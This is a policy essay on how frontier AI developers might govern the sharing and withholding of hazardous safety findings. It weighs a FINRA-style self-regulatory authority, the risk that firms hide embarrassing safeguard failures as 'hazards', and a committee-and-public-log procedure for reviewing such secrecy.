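FINRA's power comes from federal law. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put it out of business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only US agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. That may explain the suggestion that a securities regulator should supervise the testing of AI models.

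A purely private authority could copy FINRA's committees and rulebook but would lack FINRA's power over its members. If one of the six firms published the prompting method and the authority fined it, the firm could refuse to pay and resign. The authority could withdraw a certificate or sue under a membership contract, but it could not stop the firm from selling its models. It would have no power over a developer that had never joined.

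A body without state backing would also have trouble finding out what had happened. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body without guaranteed access to models can evaluate only what companies choose to show it. A membership contract could promise access, but a firm with something serious to hide might break the contract rather than grant it.

The SEC's supervision gives FINRA authority and also protects brokerages from FINRA. Without a similar supervisor, a small developer that thought the authority had treated it unfairly would have to rely on the authority's own appeals process or bring a costly lawsuit. Lawfare published a case for using federally supervised self-regulatory bodies to solve the collective-action problem in AI safety. Under the private plan, by contrast, a firm could escape the rules by declining to join.

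OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, is more optimistic about what companies can do on their own. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Lehane says the three firms don't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, and cites airlines as companies that have long helped each other with it. The comparison supports exchanging warnings but is less useful for penalties, because airlines also answer to a government regulator that can ground their planes.

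FINRA is an imperfect model even with its legal powers. Its rules require public representatives to outnumber industry representatives on its board, yet critics still worry that the public members' conflicts of interest will gradually shift the board's priorities. As the Council on Foreign Relations article points out, no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas an AI authority with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. If it also stored each firm's hazardous findings, one break-in could expose them all. It would be safer for its inspectors to examine findings at the firms' offices and take no copies.

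### The case against joint secrecy

Better enforcement is desirable only if the firms are withholding the right findings. Suppose one firm discovers that its safeguards against biological misuse fail half the time. Publishing the prompts that defeat them would be hazardous, but publishing the failure rate would mainly embarrass the firm. By classifying the whole result as a hazard, the firm avoids bad publicity and looks responsible. Its rivals may have similar results and willingly accept the classification. Stronger penalties for disclosure would then make it harder for any of them to tell the public about the failures.

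Independent researchers would lose evidence too. If the six firms announce that new filters stop the prompting method, outsiders cannot test the claim without the prompts. Outside checks are already rare in this field. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none whose central claim had an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break it. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, but the finding suggests that outsiders have little spare capacity to make up for withheld evidence. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed independent verification of safety claims and legal powers to obtain access to models among the gaps in regulation.

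Closed sharing can still spread more safety research than insisting on openness would. A company's lawyers and press office may let a researcher send a worrying result to five rivals even if they would never let the researcher publish it. Without the Frontier Model Forum's private channel, nobody outside the company would see such a result. The objection to closed sharing is therefore strongest for results that a firm would have published if it had not joined the forum, such as academic-style work on jailbreaks.

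It is hard to judge how much the Frontier Model Forum achieves in this respect. Some industry groups are powerful and independent, while others are an easy source of good publicity, and a signed agreement doesn't show which kind this one is. It would help to know its budget, how many people work on it full time, whom they answer to, and how many employees of the member firms do its work as part of their jobs.

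Members could also gain an advantage over other developers. Early warning of attacks makes their models safer, which gives large customers a reason to avoid other suppliers. A certification scheme could widen the gap. If its tests drew on dangerous prompts that members had exchanged and trained against, a newcomer might fail because it had never seen similar ones. The authority could reduce this problem by giving every applicant the same practice material and keeping the real test questions from members as well.

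Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but disputes who should write the rules, who should have a say in them and whom they should protect. Cohere competes with these companies, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, similarly worries about rules that lock in a few incumbents at the public's expense. Steele would allow self-regulatory bodies a narrow role, with public oversight in the lead.

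### A committee to review secrecy

Navaie's review procedure, published in July 2026, is meant to make decisions to withhold findings accountable without revealing the findings. Each decision goes to a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who had no part in the study, and an outside expert in the subject.

The committee signs a form that records the possible misuse, the likely harm, ways to reduce that harm, how much to release and when to reconsider. A missing part is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee chooses how much to release on a scale that runs from full publication, through publication with details removed and access for vetted outsiders, to delayed release. The scale has no step for permanent secrecy, so the committee would have to keep renewing the delay for an elicitation method that may never be safe to publish.

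The public log lists the category of material withheld, the committee members' names, the level of restriction and the date of the next review. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or a failure to reconsider on time. A second committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must be new.

This would make it harder for firms to withhold embarrassing findings by calling them hazardous. A firm that wanted to hide its safeguards' failure rate would have to explain in writing how publishing the rate could help a terrorist, and named people would have to sign the explanation. Firms that chose to give vetted outsiders access could also provide independent researchers with the prompts they need to test a filter.

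The safeguards are weaker inside companies. Where the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a firm's own safety team can replace the outside expert. The safety reviewer must be independent of the study but not necessarily of the firm, so every member of the committee could be an employee. Navaie requires a named external reviewer when the research claims to reduce catastrophic risk, and a formal standing body when the claim helps to justify releasing a model or making a governance decision. These requirements depend on what a paper claims about safety rather than on how dangerous its contents are, so a prompting method found in exploratory work might get the lightest review even if it were the firm's most hazardous finding.

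The committee also sees only what somebody brings to it, so a firm can avoid the procedure by never writing up a bad result. An outside reviewer who could inspect the firm's internal list of withheld findings would help. If a firm had withheld 20 findings and four were embarrassing rather than hazardous, a reviewer who picked five at random would have a 72% chance of finding at least one of the four. But a firm could keep the worst findings off the list, so the reviewer would also need to talk to employees in confidence.

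The procedure does least to reduce members' advantage over outsiders. A newcomer can read in the log that a rival has withheld an attack on safeguards, but won't learn how to defend against it unless the committee grants access. The group could require its members to consider every affected developer, including those outside the agreement, when they decide who may see a finding.

### What the public log would tell rivals

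If a log entry lists "elicitation methods, biology", is signed by a virologist and sets a review in six months, competitors and attackers can get a good idea of what the firm found and how soon it expects a remedy.

A firm can hide a rare discovery among ordinary restrictions, because an entry reveals less when the firm often posts similar ones. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a firm has found a way to extract weapons knowledge from its model. If the firm posts an entry only after such a discovery, seeing one makes the rival certain. If the firm also withholds routine biological test material, and so would post an identical entry in half of all quarters anyway, the entry raises the rival's estimate only to about 18%.

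Firms could reveal even less in the log by publishing yearly totals in broad categories and having the same standing committee sign every decision. Each change would make the log less useful to critics, who could no longer challenge a particular restriction. As a compromise, firms could give an independent reviewer the detailed log immediately and publish the totals later. The public would then have to trust the reviewer, which is still better than trusting the firm alone.

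Separate committees would also bring back the unilateralist's curse. If six firms held the prompting method and each committee had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing to restrict it, there would be a 26% chance that at least one refused and the method became public. The two firms that already have it could use a joint committee only if they knew about each other. An outside reviewer who served all six firms could notice the match and arrange the joint review, but would have to tell each finder that another exists, which is a small disclosure compared with revealing the method.

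Navaie acknowledges that a firm has little reason to adopt such rules alone, since it bears the cost and delay while competitors do not, and proposes that journals, research funders or regulators require them. But large AI developers can do without journals and outside grants, and relying on regulators would involve the state again. A private certifier or insurer would have more influence over these firms than journals or funders, and could make the review committee a condition of certification or cover.
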